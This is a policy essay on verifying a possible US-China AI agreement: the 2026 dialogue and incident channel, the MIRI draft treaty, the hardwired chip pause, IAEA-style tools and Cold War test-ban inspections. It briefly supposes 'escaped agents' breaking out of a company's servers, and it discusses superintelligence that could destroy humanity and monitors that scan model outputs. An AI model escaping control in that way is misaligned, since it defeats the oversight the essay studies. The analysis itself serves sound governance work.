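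A second step would be for the two governments to agree on what counts as a serious incident or a dangerous capability, so that a warning means the same thing to both. They could do this without exposing a model or opening a data centre to inspectors, but they would still need to find officials able to make the judgement.

The lack of verification matters more for a pledge to keep humans in control of military decisions, although that pledge sounds equally modest. An outsider can't easily tell whether a commander made a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. He wants clearly defined limits on which decisions must stay with people. Without them, even a government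 that meant to keep the pledge would find it hard to apply.

Chinese experts have pressed for dialogue too. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A month earlier, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged the two governments to revive their official talks. Neither was stating government policy. But the official newspaper *People's Daily* also described AI safety as a shared challenge just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

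American supporters of dialogue with China want different things from it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants officials to discuss how humans might lose control of the most advanced models, though it expects no treaty to result. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, favours continuous contact and voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments, and even "verifiable metrics" that could pass for an achievement at a summit. The institute values the old hotline for communication in a crisis, not for producing arms control treaties. Supporters of the same incident channel could therefore disagree about whether it should lead to verified limits.

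### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai trace the official dialogue to November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to start talks on AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

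Later accounts are more critical. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch in which the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The official American list of Chinese participants is more mixed. It includes the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator as well as the foreign ministry, though it doesn't show how much their representatives knew about AI. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports similar private complaints and adds that, a few months later, the United States organized a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China.

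The two presidents did reach one understanding in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, interprets this broadly as an agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The quoted words cover only the decision itself, so they would still allow a military to use AI to interpret early-warning data or suggest options to a president. War on the Rocks warns that either use could push leaders towards escalation.

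After Trump returned to office, the official talks largely stalled and the two governments argued mainly about chip exports. They revived the idea of official talks at his summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and China was the first to announce it formally. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the announcement by foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun on 19 May. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, although Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it informally.

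The dialogue took shape in September as part of trade diplomacy. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead their countries' economic talks. China's commerce ministry said they would also lead the talks on AI and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The R Street Institute objects that the US Treasury is the wrong body to set technical norms for AI safety. Finance officials do have regular access to each other, which the Geneva process lacked, but they also negotiate tariffs, so a worsening trade dispute can set back their talks on AI safety.

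During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called the subject "artificial intelligence", while the Americans called it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the new term. China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter further.

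Diplomats can hold a conversation using both "AI" and "superintelligence" (SI) for the same subject. An agreement with legal definitions would be harder, because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A lawyer could then argue that a fraud committed with an ordinary chatbot was an "AI-related incident" but not an "SI incident".

Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access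 to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions. The Chinese readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

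The understanding on military AI became public the next day, when Bessent described it on CNBC. VOA notes that none of the written statements after the talks included it. Bessent's wording also varied, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone choosing a single target might fall under the first version but not the second.

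| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Human control | Humans take part in military decisions, or at least in major operations | AI always remains under human control, with no specific mention of the military |
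| Global rules | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | The United Nations should be the main channel |

The last difference could matter most if the two governments ever want to bring in other countries. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo was asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for global AI governance. He replied that China supports the UN as the main channel and described talks with Washington as another important path. The two governments therefore start from opposite positions on how to seek other countries' cooperation.

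In September, the two sides scheduled their next AI session for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What an incident channel could carry

An incident channel is useful only if the governments at each end know what has happened, but private companies build and run most of the systems likely to cause trouble. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a settled institution for judging the risks of the most advanced models. A US executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but participation is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it.

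China has a similar problem. Many bodies, including the internet regulator, the science, industry and foreign ministries, the security services and the army, have some claim to assess frontier AI, but none has clear authority to do so. If an American official reported that a model had helped somebody attack a power grid, it isn't obvious which Chinese office would evaluate the warning or have the power to act on it.

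In the example of the escaped agents, the company's engineers may notice the break-in on Monday night. If they consult lawyers until Thursday before telling Washington, the government can't warn Beijing before then, however good the link between them. By that time Chinese investigators may have found the American servers themselves and drawn their own conclusion. A domestic rule requiring companies to report within hours would improve the channel more than better equipment would, but legislators or regulators would have to impose it on an industry they also want to win the race.

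Confidence-building measures therefore avoid only part of the political problem. They spare the two states a dispute over admitting foreign inspectors, but they still face political obstacles within each state, which Panda and McKeon identify as one of two main obstacles. Asia Society expects at least one or two years of work before a layered set of arrangements emerges, and it doubts that the result will be a single arms control treaty.

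### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Panda and McKeon's argument rests on nuclear history, which many researchers think is a poor guide to AI. Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Her review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), lists the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, companies do much of the AI development, and experts disagree about the dangers. AI also changes quickly and in directions that are hard to predict. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further, calling AI policy built on the comparison "conceptually flawed".

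Panda shares some of these doubts. He and Chris LaRoche published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the trouble with the analogy shortly before his article with McKeon. The later article calls the comparison "troubled" but treats verification as one area where it is still a useful guide.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds. She finds that researchers often use it in ways that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. Researchers can still learn from a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI, as long as they can explain why it would fail.

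That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but Panda and McKeon are making a prediction, which requires some real similarity between nuclear and AI agreements. The politics are similar, since governments still guard secrets, distrust rivals and answer to legislatures. The balance between political and technical obstacles is less certain to carry over. Cold War negotiators could choose to count missile silos and submarines, which were visible to satellites and slow to rebuild. AI negotiators can count chips, but the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Technology may therefore limit AI agreements more than it limited nuclear ones, even if the political obstacles are just as large.

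Hatz's summary of the early nuclear record also suggests why politics might block an agreement between unequal rivals. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping others from getting the bomb.

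China could see a limit on AI training in the same way. The United States restricts its access to advanced chips, and Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. A treaty that froze training in both countries at current levels would protect that lead. Better sensors would make the freeze more reliable, but they would not resolve a government's objections to its terms. Daley's notification scheme avoids some of this problem because both countries could continue training.

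Political limits can also move quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe, in another study Hatz reviews, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when leading figures seriously considered giving up the American nuclear monopoly. The shock of the bomb made extreme proposals respectable for a while, before the Cold War, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics weakened support for them. The alarm over Mythos changed US-China diplomacy on AI within months, though so far it has produced only talks. Anyone who wants the next shock to produce more than talks would need to have proposals ready beforehand, and the nuclear case suggests that the opportunity might last only a few years.

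Cooperation on safety also has a mixed record. Ding, also in Hatz's review, examined cases in which the United States shared nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union or Russia and with China. He found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing AI models could face the same difficulty. Officials could share a general checklist fairly safely, but a detailed test for dangerous cyber abilities might show the other side which attacks work.

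## The view that states should negotiate a binding treaty with inspectors now

Some researchers doubt that governments have time to wait for better verification tools or better relations before AI becomes dangerous. They want states to start negotiating a binding agreement, with inspectors, while the tools are still unfinished. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), includes a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary.

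Supporters of this view argue first that delay would make a treaty harder to verify. AI chips keep spreading to more places, and governments that come to see superintelligence as a strategic prize may start building large secret data centres, which probably don't exist yet. Inspectors would also have more to check once someone has trained a dangerous model. Until then, they only need to look for new training. Afterwards, they must also monitor what people do with the model, which would be much more invasive.

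The draft includes a default rule to address the obvious objection that the verification tools don't work yet. If inspectors can't establish what a site's chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and the inspectors check that they stay off. Confirming that a building is drawing no power is far easier than confirming that running chips aren't training a model. Under this rule, immature technology would lose the operator money instead of putting the other country's security at risk.

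Inspectors can also do some of the monitoring that sensors would otherwise do. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to leading AI companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. Some private businesses already accept permanent inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government. A Chinese official reading an American company's messages would learn much more than whether the company was complying, and would still miss any undeclared laboratory.

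Scher and colleagues concede that neither government wants such a treaty today, but they want a text ready for when leaders change their minds. Few people have written one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier attempt, proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A finished draft saves governments the time of writing clauses, but they would still have to bargain over them, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I on and off for nine years.

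### The MIRI draft

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first check the code. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

To make this enforceable, owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so breaking the ban with an exempt cluster would be impractical.

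That calculation holds only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the same sixteen chips could train it in a week. The draft therefore also bans research into better general training methods, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips.

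| Question | Clause in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Who must join? | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible; outsiders would normally be refused AI chips |
| Who inspects? | A technical body coordinates the work, while the United States and China also run their own verification |
| Who decides? | An Executive Council, at first made up of those two countries, by consensus |
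| What follows a breach? | Extra monitoring, loss of AI hardware or sanctions; as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |
| How does a party leave? | With 12 months' notice, after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. It already accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

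The consensus rule is a more serious weakness. Suppose American satellites spot an undeclared building in China that might hold chips. China would have five days to explain it. If Washington was not satisfied, it could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council called for one, China would have to open the building within 24 hours. But the Council could do so only by consensus, and China would have a seat on it. China would also have to approve the inspectors. These rules would work well enough against a third country, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each block an inspection of their own sites.

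If the Council is deadlocked, the draft allows "Protective Actions". Any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could act alone, normally after trying measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb the site. The other parties promise in advance not to treat this as aggression, and the Council reviews it afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas China has them and might well ignore its promise if the United States bombed one of its data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent. That is plausible, but if deterrence failed, nobody could safely carry out the threat against a nuclear-armed state.

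The exit clause has a similar problem, because a government that leaves to build better AI must first help the others make sure it can't. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond any withdrawal clause they readily found, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also discuss switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

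### Controlling chip production instead of computation

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained to the science magazine Nautilus that, for about ten years, factories would make "inference-only" chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. The new chips would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed to train new ones. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add that operators would retire their old chips as the new ones became available. Mint ran the same article in English.

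Inspectors have to keep checking what each ordinary AI chip is doing, but if a chip can't train models, they can do most of the checking once, at the factory. There are few factories to watch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the number of plants able to make chips below 14 nanometres at fewer than two dozen in 2023. The most advanced plants depend on machines from ASML, each of which takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. China has come closest to building its own supply chain, but Fithian says it still needs foreign components.

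The plan also partly solves the problem of shrinking warning time that Gan identified. If factories stop making training chips, the stock of training compute stops growing. Chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a hidden reserve would lose value while the pause lasted.

Inspectors would still need to check the new chips. The article *Hardwired* describes an early example, the HC1, made by the Toronto start-up Taalas with a small Llama model from Meta permanently etched into its circuits. It uses no high-bandwidth memory, while today's AI chips contain a lot, so a factory inspector could easily tell the two apart. But the HC1 does have some rewritable memory for adapters, small add-ons that change how the model behaves. Negotiators would have to decide how much rewriting an "inference-only" chip may allow. Inspectors could then take random samples from the production line and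 cut them open, which they can't do with every chip in a data centre.

Existing chips are a bigger difficulty, because until operators retire them, somebody has to find them and make sure they aren't being used to train AI. Fithian is not very worried about this. He says OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and an operation of that size is hard to disguise. He also expects most owners to be traceable because companies report expensive equipment to the tax authorities. That is a good argument about American companies, but a secret state programme would have no tax reason to report its chips. Scher and Thiergart think a million chips might remain untraced, which would be enough for several clusters of the size that trained Astra if someone could bring them together. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that countries might not sustain a pause without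 a sufficiently complete census of chips.

The MIRI draft can tolerate far less cheating than the hardwired pause. It aims to hold training below today's frontier, so it tries to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. The hardwired pause only has to keep anyone from moving well beyond the frontier, so small violations matter much less at first.

They would matter more each year if training methods kept improving. At the threefold annual rate in the MIRI paper, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years and only two after ten. Progress would almost certainly slow once researchers could no longer test their ideas at scale, so this is close to a worst case. But it shows that controlling chip production alone can't guarantee a ten-year pause. The forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out* uses "breakdown point" for the size at which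 a training run becomes too small to police. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of their pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. The MIRI draft's ban on research is meant to control that rate, but it would do much more harm to science.

Holliday describes the hardwired pause as a template that governments could adapt. His article with Fithian and Eichengreen does not specify an inspecting body, voting rules, penalties or an exit clause. It relies instead on the logic of a repeated game, in which a government that cheats gains now but loses the benefits of cooperation later. Leaving would also become slow once the old chips were gone, because a country that wanted to race again would first have to restart production, and its rivals would probably notice.

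### What AI inspectors could borrow from the IAEA

A new inspectorate could adapt some methods from nuclear safeguards. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for an equivalent of each for AI models and for computing hardware. She considered how complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. She took no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

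The tool she rates most feasible is the agency's database of news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activity. Software adds new items twice a day, and analysts correct its mistakes, often in less than an hour. Independent researchers could build a public version for AI without permission from any government or company. It would have gaps, but it could help inspectors decide where to look.

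Voluntary reporting needs more adaptation for AI. Some states tell the IAEA about uranium exports and other trade that they have no duty to declare. In AI, most of the equivalent information belongs to companies, and there is no agency to receive it. Krawec therefore suggests that companies publish more about incidents, outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She rates this as moderately feasible because it depends on whether companies are willing.

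Krawec gives inventory lists a low rating. Nuclear sites itemise all their material, and the IAEA checks whether the amounts that arrived, left and remained add up. Companies know what equipment they own, so a data centre could list its chips, memory and cooling equipment in the same way, but no international body has the power to demand it. The MIRI draft would require a similar register of chips every 90 days, so her low rating is partly an argument for negotiating such a body early.

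Many of the IAEA's other tools depend on measuring nuclear material, which probably makes them the hardest to apply to AI. Diverting a kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a chip used for forbidden training can stay in its rack, so the inventory still balances. An AI inspectorate would need separate evidence of how the chips had been used.

### Whether the leaders would join

A government that expects to win the AI race has little reason to agree to stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, but they argue that winning is worthless if superintelligence kills everyone, and that a government that understood the risk should be persuaded by even a 10% chance of extinction.

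This works only on leaders who accept the estimate. The hardwired pause starts from a similar assumption. Holliday says the researchers studied only a case in which each country wants to pause if it can be confident that the other is pausing. Neither proposal gives today's leaders a new reason to join.

Some evidence suggests that the United States would lose less than it fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and research. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and might slow down too. But this argument is awkward for treaty supporters, because ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need China's agreement to regulate. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would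 catch up after only about six months of an American pause.

China's interests are also uncertain. According to Fithian, China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, so it might welcome an end to a race it is losing on chips. But a pause would preserve the American lead, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for access to American models, or for time to catch up first.

Starting later would require less of both countries now. Gan describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, let AI reach the level of top human experts, and pause from 2035 to 2040. The plan's lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". Companies would get six more years of progress, and engineers would have time to improve their sensors. But by then inspectors would have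 to control how people use highly capable models that already exist, which is the problem the MIRI team wants to avoid.

### Whether early rules would fix the wrong definitions

Definitions written now could look mistaken within a few years. Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI, adapted from an American whistleblower bill, is "possibly too broad" and should not cover spellcheckers. But if the definition were too narrow, covering only machine learning, a ban might push researchers towards other methods.

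The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so in practice the draft relies more on its numerical training limits than on the definition. It presumes that anyone who breaks those limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

The draft makes those numbers easy to change. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, although the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Annexes would hold the finer details, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection procedures to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA. This is a good answer to the objection that a treaty would be too rigid, as long as the United States and China agree. If the United States wanted a lower threshold and China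 didn't, the old one would return after thirty days, however much training methods had improved.

A change in how AI improves would be harder to deal with, because both proposals mainly target training and would do little to limit gains from extra computation when a finished model answers. Scher and colleagues mention this trend and say their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. The hardwired pause might be even harder to correct, because governments would have to switch off or replace millions of chips if the model etched into them turned out to be dangerous.

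In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the online law journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of AI in ways that others can verify and audit. Rules on deployment could apply to a model that becomes more capable without new training, but somebody would have to monitor its everyday use. Scher considers one version of this monitoring, in which software scans every prompt and output for signs of forbidden research. He thinks it would give high confidence only if the monitors covered virtually every relevant cluster, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

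## What must be detected, and how surely

Every method described so far would miss some cheating. Negotiators therefore have to decide what size of breach they must be able to detect, and with what probability. The United States and the Soviet Union faced that choice in 1963, when they argued over how often foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

### Three inspections or seven

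In February 1963 William Foster, who ran the US disarmament agency, told CIA director John McCone that he expected 40 or 50 events a year in the Soviet Union that might be either earthquakes or bombs. McCone's notes survive as the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Intelligence might explain as many as half of the events. American policy was to ask for ten inspections a year, but Foster thought six would be enough. His staff believed that the Soviet Union could probably hide one small test, or maybe a few, but would risk discovery if it tried a series long enough to matter.

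McCone heard the same figures and was more pessimistic. He thought the treaty would stop the United States from improving its weapons, with no guarantee that the Soviets would stop improving theirs. Foster was also counting on intercepted communications, which the Soviet Union could cut off by building land lines.

The American number did have some connection to seismology. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes a 1960 proposal to inspect about 30% of unidentified events, which Washington expected to mean twenty inspections a year. Later research showed that the Soviet Union had fewer shallow earthquakes than the Americans had assumed, and the Americans lowered their demand. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that it had gone from between twelve and twenty inspections to between eight and ten. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans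 cut the number to seven in February 1963.

If intelligence could explain half the events Foster expected, seven inspections would have covered about a third of the rest, close to the share proposed in 1960. American officials judged that such a share would deter cheating, but nothing in seismology required a third rather than a tenth or a half.

Khrushchev's figure of three inspections had no such basis. He often said that any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The two sides also misunderstood each other. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally to a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets believed he had offered two to four, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept that offer. The two sides also hadn't agreed on what an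 inspection would involve. The US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, complained that nobody had a satisfactory answer to the question "the number of what?", according to a United Nations record of the Geneva talks.

By April 1963 the gap may have been very small. A newspaper report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, cited unnamed sources who said Washington and London had offered about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, against Khrushchev's two or three.

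On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even those. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, cabled that there was "obviously no use arguing point", as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. Harriman and his British colleague offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor with its own instruments. They left out underground tests because only those seemed to require inspectors on the other side's soil. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted a treaty quickly to isolate China, which would refuse to join.

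American politics also favoured the narrower treaty. Richards and Zavales think a comprehensive ban would have lacked enough support in Congress even if Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections. The Senate approved the partial ban by 80 votes to 19.

Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor such tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963. Yet the American position on inspections had not changed in ten years, according to a critical statement in the Congressional Record in 1973. Doubts about seismology had helped to defeat a comprehensive ban, but countries did not agree on one until 1996, decades after seismology had improved.

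### Detection in time to respond

In 1962, a panel led by Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defence, estimated that the proposed monitoring network would detect explosions of 1.5 to 3 kilotons or more in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. Nitze pointed out that smaller tests, which the network could miss, would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapons development.

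He made this into a general test in the 1980s, while negotiating the INF Treaty. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes his definition of "effective" verification, which requires that a government be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

The test allows violations that make no military difference, which would probably include one extra missile in an arsenal of thousands. But a government fails the test if it detects a serious violation too late to act, however certain it is. It also needs a response that works, and Ifft, in a working paper for the Deep Cuts arms control project, calls responses to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification.

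Officials can agree on Nitze's words and still disagree about which violations are significant. In the 1970s the American requirement was "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced it with "effective" verification and emphasized on-site inspection more, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. In 1985 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, traced the change to military doctrine. Officials who asked for "adequate" verification thought that small changes in the balance between two huge arsenals didn't matter, while those who asked for "effective" verification saw value in even a marginal superiority and so worried about smaller violations.

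SIPRI nevertheless concluded that the only workable standard was to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, which is almost exactly Nitze's standard. According to the foreword to the 1985 book on verification that Krass wrote at SIPRI, such disputes often hide a disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

### How nuclear agreements defined a breach

Inspectors can't measure "militarily significant" directly, so the IAEA translated it into kilograms and months. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This amount allows for material lost in manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass needed for a chain reaction. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components.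 The detection goals below come from the glossary's 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
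| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals are compromises. A state with plutonium metal might make it into weapon components in ten days, but the goal allows a month to detect the theft. This gap is less alarming than it looks, because the ten-day estimate assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency may allow even longer for states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

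The 2001 glossary also sets probabilities for checking the accounts. Inspectors plan their samples to give a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where they want high assurance, and 20% where they will accept low assurance. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, because they have to investigate each one. The agency also looks for "protracted diversion", in which a state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for the fourteen data centres that each stay within their allowance of unexplained chip-hours.

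American and Soviet negotiators used counting rules to simplify what inspectors had to measure. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers because nobody could verify warheads without inspections that Moscow refused. START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads and counted them by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. Inspectors could open a missile and check that it carried no more than its assigned number. A heavy bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could hold many bombs. Both governments knew that this total was wrong, but they used it because it was the one they could check.

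A counting rule works only if inspectors can tell one kind of object from another. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, an intermediate-range missile, but allowed the long-range SS-25. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets continued to assemble the SS-25 at a plant in Votkinsk and declared it "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable" with the SS-20. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors around one designated plant on the other's territory. The Americans chose to watch the gates at Votkinsk because every finished missile had to leave through them.

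Missile bases had no such gate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes short-notice visits of up to 24 hours by teams of at most ten people. They carried detectors that could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads gave off. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so the inspectors didn't have to see either warhead design.

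Even this careful arrangement led to a dispute in March 1990, when the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan, the American machine for X-raying railcars at Votkinsk, was ready for use. A Soviet missile left the plant during the dispute, as The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* recounts. The two sides settled the matter within weeks by changing the machine and its operating procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

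AI inspectors would face this difficulty in every data centre, because the same racks can do permitted and forbidden work. The power dip that Gargiulo and Kulp found is an early equivalent of the neutron reading. It can show that a chip is training a model, but not whether the run is just below or just above the permitted total. Inspectors also need a reliable count of the chips and hours involved to work that out.

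### How many sites to inspect

Suppose an agreement covers 100 declared data centres, five of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit ten at random. They miss all five violators only if every site they choose is one of the 95 honest ones. The chance of that is:

95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91 ≈ 0.58

They therefore have a 42% chance of finding at least one violator. For N sites, d violators and n inspections, the formula is:

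P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b sites from a. With 36 inspections the probability is 89.9%, so the inspectors need 37 to pass 90%. Five would be enough for the IAEA's "low" level of 20%, so high assurance takes about seven times as many inspections as low assurance.

The chance of detection depends heavily on the number of violators. If only one of the 100 sites is cheating, inspecting 37 sites gives a 37% chance of finding it, and inspectors must visit 90 sites to reach 90%.

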